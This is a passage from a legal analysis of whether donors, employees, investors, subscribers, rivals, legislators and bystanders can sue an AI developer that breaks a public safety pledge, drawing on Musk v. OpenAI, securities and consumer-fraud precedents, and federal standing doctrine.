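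The judge set out the evidence in a January 2026 ruling, reproduced as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop paying unless they committed to the nonprofit. Sam Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about it, and Greg Brockman gave a similar assurance. That November, Brockman wrote in his private files that they could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. It maintained at trial that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

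Few plaintiffs find notes like Brockman's, but Musk still had trouble proving reliance. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and he stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million. OpenAI argued that he could not have believed its reassurances. Musk answered that they had persuaded him, since he kept paying the rent until September 2020. The judge thought a jury should decide. Even if the jury had believed him, he could not have relied on the reassurances when he gave most of the money, because nobody had reassured him yet. He paid just under $10 million, about a quarter of the total, after leaving the board in February 2018.

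No jury decided, because Musk dropped the fraud claims just before the trial. Of the 26 claims in his complaint, only unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust remained, as Mekelburg and Burnson reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (2026). A claim for breach of trust depends on the terms on which the donor gave the money, not on whether he believed a lie.

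When the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. A gift can create a trust if it is made for a specific purpose, but not if it is made for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he gave on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. In her 2026 ruling, the judge let that dispute go to trial and held that a donor may enforce the terms of his own gift. She relied on a 1964 California case that allowed people with a special interest in a charity to sue but guarded against suits by the general public. The donor in the invented case would therefore do best to show that she gave money specifically for outside evaluations, because having read the public pledge would not make her gift conditional on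 it.

Musk lost because he sued too late. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had missed the deadlines, and the judge accepted the verdict (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). He had filed in August 2024, and any harm had to have occurred after August 2021 for the first claim and after August 2022 for the second (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

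The sooner a donor in his position suspects that a promise is false, the harder it is to show that he relied on it, and the sooner the time limit for suing may start to run. If he suspects nothing for years, the defendant will argue that he should have. When a developer abandons a pledge gradually, it is also hard to tell when the breach happened.

Musk said he would appeal. Parts of the lawsuit were still pending, so he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language analysis that follows the court record into August 2026, found that she had not entered one and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), from late November, mentions only his stated intention to appeal. An appeal might be difficult because when he should have known is a question of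 fact. According to DW, the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

### Employees

The judge in Musk's case took the rule about insincere promises from *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), a dispute over a job. Andrew Lazar left a post in New York and moved his family to Los Angeles to work for Rykoff-Sexton, a food-service company. He alleged that the company had assured him it was financially strong and his job was secure, while it was planning a merger of departments that would eliminate the job. The California Supreme Court allowed him to sue for fraud.

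The employee in the invented case also changed her plans because of what a company told her. Section 531 requires that the developer had reason to expect people to act on the pledge when they chose where to work. If its chief executive had written, as Amodei has, that responsible practices attract recruits, that would be evidence that it did. Her case would be stronger still if an interviewer had repeated the pledge to her.

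If an employee joined because of the developer's pledge, and the developer was then keeping it and meant to go on keeping it, the statement she relied on was true. She could complain only that she stayed after it became false, and would need evidence that she would otherwise have left. She also needs a financial loss. If she turned down an offer of $400,000 a year to earn $350,000 at the developer, she can point to a loss of $50,000 a year. If the developer paid more, she may have spent a year on work she thinks wrong without losing anything that the law of fraud compensates.

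Promissory estoppel could help the employee in the invented case if the pledge was sincere. In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), a man resigned from his job to take one the company had promised him, and a California appeal court let him claim the wages he would have earned had he stayed. But he never got the promised job, while the employee did get hers, and a court may see the pledge as a reason she wanted the job rather than one of its terms.

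### Legislators

Legislators may have relied on AI companies' promises more than anyone else. The White House commitments of 2023 were to last only until regulation was in place, so governments had reason to treat them as a stopgap. If a legislature delayed a law because it believed a developer's pledge, everyone in its jurisdiction went without the law's protection.

A citizen cannot sue over this because the legislature, not the citizen, relied on the pledge. Fraud law ordinarily requires the plaintiff's own reliance, although there are exceptions. In *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond & Indemnity Co.* (2008), a case under the federal racketeering statute, RICO, the Supreme Court let bidders at a county's auctions of tax liens sue rivals who had lied to the county to get more than their share. But those bidders' injury followed almost automatically from the lie, while a citizen's would depend on how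 a majority of legislators would have voted and what the law would have required. She also could not make members of Congress testify about what persuaded them, because the Constitution protects them from having to answer in court for their votes. And nobody has a legal right to have a legislature pass a particular law.

Even a public body that relied on a company may have no claim. General Motors obtained tax breaks from the township of Ypsilanti in Michigan for a car plant, then later decided to close it. A judge applied promissory estoppel and ordered the company to keep production there. An appeal court reversed this in *Charter Township of Ypsilanti v. General Motors* (1993), reasoning that companies routinely emphasize jobs when they want a tax break and that this does not amount to a promise. The township had at least given up tax revenue, whereas a legislature that held off regulating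 has usually lost only time and can still pass the law.

The developer has a further defence based on the right to petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued railroads over a publicity campaign that had helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier lorries. The railroads had disguised their propaganda as the views of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that competition law did not apply to efforts to influence legislation, even deceptive ones. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it extended the rule to lobbying of executive officials, and lower courts have since applied the Noerr-Pennington doctrine to many other kinds of claim.

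It is uncertain how far the doctrine protects outright lies. In a 1972 case, the Supreme Court described misrepresentations as "condoned in the political arena" but not in court proceedings. In 2009, an appeals court held in the federal government's racketeering case against Philip Morris that the doctrine does not cover deliberate misrepresentation. The government can also prosecute someone who knowingly lies to a congressional investigation, but that does not give a citizen a right to sue.

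The doctrine should not protect a developer merely because legislators also read its pledge. If the developer posted the same pledge where it sells subscriptions, a customer who relied on it can complain about her purchase. The doctrine is a much stronger defence against a claim that the pledge kept a law from passing.

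## Loss: why private plaintiffs must have bought, sold or paid

Someone who believed a false pledge and acted on it usually has no private claim unless she also lost money because of it, and only some losses count. An investor must have traded, a consumer must have paid, and a rival must have lost business. The bystander in the invented case meets none of these conditions, but until 2004 he might have been able to sue in California anyway.

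### Investors who never traded

Blue Chip Stamps sold trading stamps, which shops gave to customers as a bonus. To end an antitrust case, it had to offer shares to retailers who used its stamps, on terms meant to be a bargain. Manor Drug Stores turned the offer down, then sued two years later, alleging that the company had deliberately made its prospectus too gloomy so that retailers would refuse the shares and the public would buy them for more. The prospectus mentioned pending lawsuits for $29 million, which later settled for less than $1 million (North, 1976, *Federal Securities Law*).

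In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that only people who bought or sold shares can seek damages under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. Lower courts had followed this purchaser-seller rule since 1952, and Congress had not changed it. The Court added that where Congress wanted to let other people sue, it had said so.

The Court's practical reasons matter more for a broken AI pledge. Even a weak lawsuit can disrupt a company's business enough that the company settles. The Court feared many more such suits if anyone could claim that she would have bought shares but for a misleading statement. Unlike a buyer, who has a record of what she bought and when, such a plaintiff would have only her own word, and she could wait to see what happened to the price before saying how many shares she would have bought.

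Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, accused the majority of "a preternatural solicitousness for corporate well-being". He would have required only a logical connection between the fraud and a sale or purchase of shares. North thought the rule sensible in most cases but too rigid in this one. Companies seldom profit from discouraging buyers, but Blue Chip could, and the retailers were a defined group that had received a specific offer.

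The rule excludes a shareholder who bought before the developer posted its pledge and kept her shares because of the pledge. California lets such holders sue for fraud under state law (*Small v. Fritz*). But in *Merrill Lynch v. Dabit* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute bars most state-law fraud class actions over listed shares, including those brought by holders. A holder can still sue alone, but this is rarely worthwhile for a small stake.

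An investor who bought shares in a company other than the one that made the promise may not be able to sue. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that shareholders of IFF, a maker of flavours and fragrances, could not sue Frutarom, a company IFF had acquired, over what Frutarom had said about itself. On that reasoning, someone who bought shares in Microsoft because of its stake in OpenAI could not sue OpenAI under Rule 10b-5 for a false safety pledge.

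### Investors who paid too much

Even an investor who bought at an inflated price has not necessarily lost anything. Dura Pharmaceuticals told investors it expected approval for an asthma spray device. Its shares fell sharply in February 1998, when it forecast lower earnings because of weak drug sales. When it announced months later that the regulator would not approve the device, the shares dipped but recovered almost completely within a week.

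In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the investors argued that they had lost money when they bought, because the false statements had raised the price. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Stephen Breyer began from the rule that a private plaintiff must prove that the fraud "caused an economic loss", a requirement courts call loss causation (reproduced in JURIST's *Securities fraud claims ruling*, 2005).

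Suppose the stock-exchange shareholder pays $100 for a share that would trade at $98 if the market knew about the skipped evaluation. She has no loss yet, because she can still sell the share for $100. If she sells before the news comes out, she recovers the extra $2 and the next buyer overpays instead. If the news comes out while she holds the share and lowers the price by $2, she has a loss that the law recognizes. If the price falls to $70 that day because a competitor has also released a better model, she can still recover only the $2.

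A steep fall in the share price does not therefore prove that fraud caused the loss. The Los Angeles Times, in *Justices Raise the Bar on Stock Fraud Cases*, quoted Breyer's list of other explanations, including changed economic circumstances and new facts about an industry. Defendants will have plenty of these to point to when AI shares fall. An accident might give shareholders a much larger claim, since some courts recognize a loss when the concealed danger comes about. Before any accident, their claim depends on investors caring that the developer broke its word.

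### Nike v. Kasky

The closest precedent for a suit by a bystander is the one that Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, brought against Nike in 1998. He did not claim to have suffered any loss, or to have bought Nike's shoes because of anything the company said. California's Unfair Competition Law then allowed any person to sue on behalf of the general public, and the state's false advertising law had a similar provision.

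Critics had accused Nike of letting its suppliers in Asia underpay and abuse workers. Nike answered in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said that its suppliers' workers received at least the wages the law required, and that its code of conduct protected them from abuse and unsafe conditions. It also bought full-page advertisements about a largely favourable report by Andrew Young, a former American ambassador to the United Nations. But an audit that Nike had commissioned, leaked in 1997, had found workers in a Vietnamese factory breathing dangerous levels of chemicals.

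Kasky alleged that Nike had made false statements to protect its sales. He asked the court to make Nike give up money it had earned from the statements and pay for a campaign to correct them. Nike replied that the First Amendment protected its side of a public debate. Two lower courts agreed and dismissed the case.

The outcome depended on whether Nike's statements were commercial speech. The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, so a state can penalize a seller for an honest mistake in an advertisement. Speakers in public debate have much more protection. For example, a newspaper that falsely accuses a prominent company of mistreating workers is generally liable for defamation only if it knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

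In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky, four to three. Justice Joyce Kennard's majority opinion considered the speaker, the audience and the content of the speech. Nike was a business making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included likely customers, in order to sell its products. The court accepted that Nike's opinions on globalization would be fully protected, but it would not let a company shield false claims about its own factories by making them during a public debate.

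The majority also thought Nike was well placed to check its claims because, unlike a shopper in California, it could find out what its suppliers paid. They thought Nike was unlikely to be frightened into silence, because it had a financial interest in telling customers about itself.

Justice Ming Chin objected in dissent that the ruling put Nike at a disadvantage in the debate, because activists could exaggerate its faults with little risk while Nike could be sued over an innocent error in its reply. Justice Janice Rogers Brown argued that Nike could not separate its commercial message from its public one, because its labour practices were themselves the public issue. The American Civil Liberties Union and many news organizations supported Nike when the case reached the US Supreme Court. The news organizations worried that companies would stop answering reporters' questions.

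The U.S. Supreme Court heard argument in the case in April 2003 and dismissed it that June without deciding it. Justice John Paul Stevens, in an opinion that two colleagues largely joined, explained that the case had not reached a final judgment and that neither side had standing in federal court. He also thought the constitutional question was too difficult to decide before anyone had established the facts.

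Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, wanted to decide the case and thought Nike would probably win. Much of his objection was that the plaintiff, Kasky, was neither a public prosecutor nor an injured customer. A prosecutor has limited resources and answers to the public, and an injured customer has suffered a harm that the court can remedy. Breyer feared that laws like California's would let people with purely ideological motives take their political opponents to court. The federal government, supporting Nike, had made a similar distinction between suits by uninjured private citizens and suits by public authorities.

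The parties settled in September 2003, and Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories. No court decided whether Nike's statements were false. Nike had withheld its next public report on corporate responsibility during the case and did not publish another until 2005, which gives some support to the fear that such suits discourage disclosure. Less disclosure would be a serious problem in AI, because outsiders learn much of what they know about safeguards from the developers.

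The California court's test would probably cover the pledge in the invented case if it appeared where the developer sells subscriptions. The pledge concerns the developer's own operations, and the developer can easily check whether an evaluator has approved a model. An essay by its chief executive on why the industry should slow down would look more like Nike's views on globalization. A frontier AI framework, in which a large developer publicly explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, may contain both commercial and noncommercial speech. The statement that the company tests every model could be commercial even if an argument about international competition is not.

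### Proposition 64

On 2 November 2004, about 59% of California voters approved Proposition 64, which barred suits like Kasky's. Private plaintiffs must now show an injury in fact and lost money or property, and anyone suing on behalf of others must meet the requirements for a class action. The same limits apply under the false advertising law. The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can still sue without proving a loss.

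Supporters of the measure complained more about lawyers who used the old law to extract money from small businesses than about activists like Kasky. The Trevor Law Group, a Beverly Hills firm, had sued thousands of car repair shops and restaurants, often over minor violations listed on government websites, and pressed the owners to settle for a few thousand dollars each. Other lawyers sued nail salons. The campaign also cited travel agents who had omitted their licence numbers from their websites. A lawyer could bring such a case without an injured client, and settling was often cheaper for the business than fighting.

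Opponents included environmental and consumer groups and the attorney general, Bill Lockyer. They argued that the measure would also end worthwhile suits over pollution and privacy, and that large companies were paying for the campaign because they had faced such suits. Lockyer had used the Unfair Competition Law itself against the Trevor firm, whose lawyers gave up their licences in 2003. The state therefore had some means of punishing abuse without barring every uninjured plaintiff.

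Proposition 64 nonetheless describes Kasky's position exactly. Its findings criticize suits brought for clients who have not used the defendant's product, seen its advertising or had any other dealings with the defendant. A person whose only complaint is that an AI company endangered the public now lacks standing, even if the company's statement was a lie.

### What counts as lost money

Proposition 64 did not define "lost money or property", so the California Supreme Court had to do so in a dispute over door locks. Kwikset labelled its locksets "Made in U.S.A.", although some contained foreign parts or had been partly assembled in Mexico. James Benson sued and won at trial without having to show a loss, but voters passed Proposition 64 while the case was on appeal. He and other buyers then amended their complaint to say that the labels had persuaded them to buy the locksets.

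According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011), the appeal court accepted that the mislabelling had injured the buyers by frustrating their "patriotic desire to buy fully American-made products", but found that they had not lost money or property. The buyers had paid for locksets and received locksets that worked.

In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), Justice Kathryn Werdegar wrote for the majority that people had lost money if a label deceived them into buying a product and they "would not have purchased it otherwise" (quoted in Appellate Strategist's *California Supreme Court Establishes Economic Injury Threshold for Unfair Competition*, 2011). A buyer who cares where a lock comes from values an American one more, so she paid more for a lock falsely labelled as American than she would have paid for an honestly labelled one. The difference is the price premium.

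The court's other examples included kosher and halal meat, and diamonds that had not been used to fund a war. These examples support a subscriber's complaint about a skipped safety evaluation, because she also paid for something she could not see in the product.

Two justices dissented, and business lawyers objected that the court was undoing the voters' work. The law firm Mayer Brown (2011) wrote that the decision "further dilutes" the limits in Proposition 64. The Federalist Society's *California Supreme Court Broadly Construes Unfair Competition Law* also criticized the decision, arguing that the loss requirement had remained a substantial limit even after *Tobacco II*. The critics have a point, because almost any deceived buyer can say she would not have bought otherwise. But the decision does not help people who never bought anything, whom the voters had most clearly tried to exclude.

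Consumers can show loss more easily than investors can. In *Dura*, paying an inflated price was not enough to show loss, because an investor can resell the share at that price. A chatbot subscriber cannot resell last month's service, so her overpayment is a loss as soon as she makes it.

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and a survey finds that customers would have paid $19 for the same chatbot if they had known that no outside evaluator had approved the model. The premium is $1 a month, or $12 for the year in which the developer kept the breach secret. If two million people subscribed for that year, they overpaid by $24 million in total.

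The overpayment measures how much customers valued the promise, which may bear no relation to the danger. In the earlier example, the skipped evaluation cost outsiders an expected $1 billion, or $10 billion if the accident would kill ten times as many people, but customers overpaid by $24 million either way. They would have overpaid by the same amount if the evaluator would have approved the model and skipping the evaluation added no danger. If customers didn't care about evaluations, the overpayment would be zero, however dangerous the model was.

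Even $1 a month could be hard to prove. The developer will say that it would have charged $20 anyway, and several large developers have charged about that much for their standard plans despite having different safety policies. The smokers in *Tobacco II* had a similar difficulty. After a trial, a judge found that Philip Morris had advertised its light cigarettes deceptively but refused to order repayment because the smokers had not proved that the cigarettes were worth less than they paid. An appeals court affirmed the decision in 2015.

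A subscriber who cannot prove the amount of her loss may still be able to seek an injunction. *Kwikset* distinguished the loss required for standing from the money a plaintiff can recover, and even a small loss can be enough for standing. An injunction against the deception could also benefit people who never subscribed. But the developer could comply by deleting the pledge and continuing to run the unapproved model, in which case the public would be no safer.

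People who use a free version have paid nothing, so they have paid no premium. They may argue that they gave the developer valuable personal data because of the pledge. Federal judges in California have disagreed about whether giving up data counts as losing money or property.

### Rivals who lost customers

A competitor can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. In the leading case on who may sue under the Act, Lexmark sold printer toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to return the empty ones only to Lexmark. Static Control, which made chips that allowed other firms to refill the cartridges, alleged that Lexmark had falsely told those firms that using the chips was illegal.

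In *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2014), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that Static Control could sue Lexmark even though it did not sell cartridges and so did not compete with Lexmark directly. A plaintiff must have an injury to a commercial interest in its sales or reputation that flows directly from the deception. That happens when the deception "causes consumers to withhold trade from the plaintiff", according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary.

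Consumers cannot bring a federal claim under the Act, even if a false advertisement persuaded them to buy a subscription, although a rival that lost their business can. The lower courts had already agreed before the decision that consumers could not sue, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Clears District Court Jam Over Test for Standing in False Advertising* (2014) noted, and Scalia confirmed it.

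If the rival in the invented case spent $5 million on outside evaluations, that money is not a loss the Act covers, because the rival would have spent it even if the developer had been honest. The rival must point to customers it lost because of the pledge, such as a hospital that asked both companies about outside evaluations and then signed with the developer. It must also show that the pledge was part of the developer's commercial advertising or promotion. A document written for regulators may not qualify.

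Rivals have the money to sue and the expertise to recognize a bad evaluation. But they may hesitate, because the developer's lawyers would ask a rival that sued for its internal safety records.

### Who has lost something in the invented case

The table assumes that no accident has happened and that each person can prove the developer's pledge was false.

| Person | Loss the law could count | Main difficulty |
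| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriber who read the pledge | The premium, perhaps $12 a year | Proving that the pledge raised the price |
| Subscriber who did not read it | The same premium | Needs someone who relied on the pledge to represent her |
| Private investor | The amount by which the truth reduced the value of her shares | No daily market price to show it |
| Stock-exchange shareholder | The part of the price fall that the truth caused | Separating it from other news |
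| Donor | The whole gift, since she received nothing for it | Showing that she gave because of the pledge or on that condition |
| Employee | Pay she gave up elsewhere | She may have earned more at the developer |
| Rival | Sales that customers took to the developer | Showing that the pledge drew them away |
| Bystander | None | No purchase, payment or lost business |

The employee may have another claim, since AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. In *Yoder v. Orthomolecular Nutrition Institute* (1985), a federal appeals court treated an executive who agreed to take a job partly in return for shares as a buyer of those shares. An employee who negotiated a similar deal could therefore satisfy *Blue Chip*, but under *Dura* she would still need to show that the truth about the pledge reduced the value of her shares.

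Even if the bystander proved that the developer lied deliberately and that the lie put millions of people at risk, he would still have no money to recover. If he subscribes after learning the truth, the lie did not cause him to pay. Before Proposition 64, he could have brought a suit like Kasky's in a California court as soon as he learned of the lie. An advocacy group, by contrast, can sometimes count the staff time it diverted to fighting a deception as its own loss.

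## Standing: whether a raised risk of catastrophe is an injury

The bystander in the hypothetical case has lost no money, but he can say that the developer made him slightly more likely to die. A federal court would hear his claim only if that added risk counts as an injury in fact. Judges have accepted quite small risks of illness as injuries, mostly in pollution cases. They are warier when the harm depends on a long series of events, and at least two federal courts have rejected suits over the future dangers of AI.

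### The federal test

The Supreme Court set out the modern test for standing in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Plaintiffs must show an actual or imminent injury, caused by the conduct they challenge, that a court ruling would likely remedy. In *Lujan*, an environmental group objected to a rule that let federal agencies fund projects abroad without considering their effect on endangered species. Two of its members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the habitats of crocodiles, elephants and leopards. Both swore that they hoped to return, but neither had made plans. The Court held that intending to return "some day" did not make their injury imminent.

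The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but this did not help the group, because the Court regarded an interest in seeing the law obeyed as belonging to the public as a whole. Even if Congress allowed anyone to sue over a false safety pledge, the bystander would still need an injury of his own to sue in federal court.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers feared that the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad. Some had paid to travel and meet their contacts in person. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that their fear was too speculative to count as an injury. It listed five things that would have to happen before the government intercepted their conversations, and required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". It also held that the plaintiffs could not create an injury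 by spending money to avoid a harm that might never happen. In a footnote the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and it has since treated meeting either standard as enough.

The skipped evaluation could lead to a catastrophe only through a similar series of events. The model would need a dangerous ability that the evaluator would have caught. Somebody would have to misuse the model, or the developer would have to lose control of it. Other safeguards would have to fail, and the harm would have to reach the plaintiff.

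Two later cases dealt with harms that are hard to see. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a people-search website for describing him wrongly. The Court held that breaking a statute is not automatically a concrete injury, but that a real risk of harm sometimes is. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned 8,185 people whom a credit bureau had wrongly flagged as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The bureau had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The other 6,332 could not recover damages because nobody outside the bureau had seen their files.

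Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority in *TransUnion*, imagined a woman driving home just ahead of a reckless driver. If she arrives safely, that is "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". The bystander is in much the same position. By the time he learns of the skipped evaluation, he has lived through the year unharmed. The Court left open whether distress at knowing about a risk might count, but the bystander did not know about the risk during that year. He could still ask for an injunction, but he would have to show that the developer is running the model now or will probably run another like it, and that the danger is imminent and substantial.

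### A risk of one in a million

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government agencies, has tried to decide how large a risk must be. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet light. The judges first held that the group lacked standing. They then withdrew that opinion and accepted a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 that the rule would give a person non-fatal skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer because of the rule. (The group went on to lose the case for other reasons.)

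Suppose the developer's breach raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, and the catastrophe would kill 1 person in 100. Each person's yearly chance of dying rises by 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. Among 8 billion people, expected deaths rise by 8,000 a year. If the breach lasted five years, each person's added risk would reach about 1 in 200,000, the same as in *NRDC*, and it would be a risk of death.

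The bystander's lawyer would cite *NRDC*, but a judge could distinguish the risk of skin cancer in that case from the risk of a catastrophe. The table compares the two risks for a group with 500,000 members, assuming that members develop skin cancer independently.

| | Methyl bromide rule | Developer's breach over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added risk to each member | 1 in 200,000, of non-fatal skin cancer | 1 in 200,000, of death |
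| Expected number of members harmed | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that any member is harmed | About 92% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Number harmed if anyone is | Usually a handful | 5,000 |

The environmental group could say that some of its members would very likely get cancer, though it couldn't say which ones. A group of the same size worried about AI would have to concede that the breach will probably never hurt any of its members. A judge looking for an injury that is going to happen will find the second group's claim weaker, even though each member faces the same odds of harm and the harm would be worse.

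The same court was stricter in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007). Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that a federal standard for tyre-pressure warnings was too weak and would lead to more accidents. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, thought that if any increase in risk were enough, almost anyone could challenge almost any regulation. He required both a substantial increase in the risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. Public Citizen submitted more evidence, but the court found it insufficient in 2008.

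A catastrophic risk would have trouble meeting both requirements at once. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 before the breach, the breach doubles it, but each person's chance of dying is still only two in a million. If the yearly chance was already 1 in 10, each person's chance of dying is about 1 in 1,000, which a judge might call substantial, but the breach has raised it by only a thousandth of its earlier level.

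Some judges accept a lower probability of harm when the harm would be worse. The D.C. Circuit wrote in *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996) that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in its likelihood needed for standing. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), the Second Circuit let a man sue over the risk of catching the human form of mad cow disease from beef, although nobody had yet found the disease in American cattle. These decisions help the bystander, because few injuries are more drastic than death. But only his own death counts as his injury, however many other people the catastrophe would kill.

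In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might destroy the Earth. An appeals court held in 2010 that a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury in fact. Physicists overwhelmingly thought the collider safe, but leaders of several AI companies have warned that their own technology could be catastrophic, so a plaintiff suing one of those companies would have better evidence of danger.

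But she cannot get the number she needs from such warnings. When Anthropic's chief executive puts the chance that AI goes very badly at 25%, he is estimating the danger from the whole technology, not how much one skipped evaluation adds to it. In *NRDC*, experts on both sides could calculate how a given amount of pesticide would affect rates of skin cancer. Nobody has a comparable model for safety evaluations, and the 1 in 10,000 figure is invented.

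Courts have rejected much more modest claims about what an AI system might do. In *Raw Story Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2024), as summarised by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, publishers objected that OpenAI had removed the copyright information from their articles and trained ChatGPT on them. They could not get an injunction because they had not shown a substantial risk that ChatGPT would reproduce the articles. In a case about Google's Gemini, according to the legal blog Inside Class Actions, users complained of data that the system "could have" accessed. The court found no injury and pointed out that users could switch the feature off. A bystander has a stronger argument in that he can't switch off a catastrophic risk, but he too is complaining about what could happen.

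### A harm that everybody shares

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, sued OpenAI in May 2025, asking a federal court to keep its products out of Hawaii until the company had adequate safeguards. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt accused OpenAI of abandoning its key safety commitments and wrote that two years of work with state legislators had come to nothing. The lawsuit itself relied on other grounds, including public nuisance and defective design.

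The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) for lack of standing. The judge quoted many passages saying AI "could" or "may" harm the state's jobs, tourism and culture, and found these harms too speculative. Hunt's expertise did not give him standing, and he had not shown how the risks would affect him differently from other residents. The judge also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a 2024 California decision where another judge had reminded plaintiffs worried about humanity's future that they were in court, "not a town hall meeting". She allowed Hunt to try again, and Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reported an amended complaint that October.

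A plaintiff can have standing to sue over a harm that many other people share. Otherwise, the most widespread dangers would be the hardest to challenge in court. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to make AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court held that they had standing although millions of other voters lacked the same information. Federal courts refuse to hear a widely shared harm, as a "generalised grievance", mainly when it is also abstract, such as a common concern that officials obey the law. In a mass tort, by contrast, the Court noted that each victim can sue even though many people suffer the same bodily injury.

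Dying in an AI catastrophe would be as personal as dying in a car crash, even if many others died too. Under *Akins*, then, the bystander's main problem should be that his risk is small and uncertain, not that everyone shares it. The passages the judge quoted in *Hunt* were mostly about a whole state's economy and culture, which are easier to call abstract than a person's own death.

He might have a better chance if he complained of a smaller harm that is already happening. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned nuclear plants challenged a law that limited the industry's liability for accidents. The Supreme Court gave them standing because the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. It did not decide whether the risk of an accident would have been enough. A neighbour of the data centre where the developer runs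 its unapproved model might similarly complain about noise and dirty air from the generators. The neighbour would need to show that the data centre would have run less if the developer had waited for the evaluator.

### Whether the broken promise caused the risk

A plaintiff must trace her injury to the conduct she is suing over. In the invented case the danger comes from running a model that no outsider has approved, and the model would be just as dangerous if the developer had never published a pledge.

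Whether the breach made the bystander less safe depends on what the court compares the breach with. Contract law compares it with the developer keeping its pledge, which would have made the bystander safer, but he has no contract. The law of deception usually compares it with the developer telling the truth. If the developer had announced that it was running the model without approval, the bystander would have been safer only if someone had then made it stop.

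A regulator, a large customer or the developer's own staff might have done so. But in *Clapper* the Supreme Court was reluctant to guess how independent people would act, so the plaintiff would need evidence, such as a letter in which a state agency explains that it closed an inquiry because of the pledge.

Redress raises the same difficulty. If a court only ordered the developer to stop lying, the developer could still run the model openly. Ordering it to stop running the model would make people safer, but the plaintiff would have to find a law that forbids running it, and the pledge would then no longer be essential to her claim. Even that order might not be enough in federal court. The judge in *Hunt* found that excluding OpenAI from Hawaii would not remedy the harms, because other companies could go on offering similar systems there.

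### Advocacy groups

An advocacy group can sue in federal court on behalf of members who have standing themselves, as the environmental group did in *NRDC*. It can also sue over its own injury. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a company had falsely told Black people that it had no apartments available. The Supreme Court let a fair-housing group sue because the lies had made it harder for the group to help people find homes and had drained its resources. Lower courts later accepted many claims by groups that had spent time and money opposing a defendant.

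The Supreme Court ended much of this in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the government's decision to relax the rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug, arguing that it had led them to spend money on studies, petitions and public education. The justices unanimously held that a group cannot "spend its way into standing" like this. They explained that in *Havens* the defendant had directly interfered with a service the plaintiff group already provided, and compared this to a manufacturer selling defective goods to a shop.

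A group that only campaigns against AI developers will now find it hard to rely on *Havens* for standing in federal court. A group that publishes safety ratings of developers might succeed. If it gave a developer a good rating because of a false pledge, then had to withdraw the rating and investigate again, the pledge would have directly damaged its work. The group would also avoid the causation problem, because its injury would come from the false statement and not from the model.

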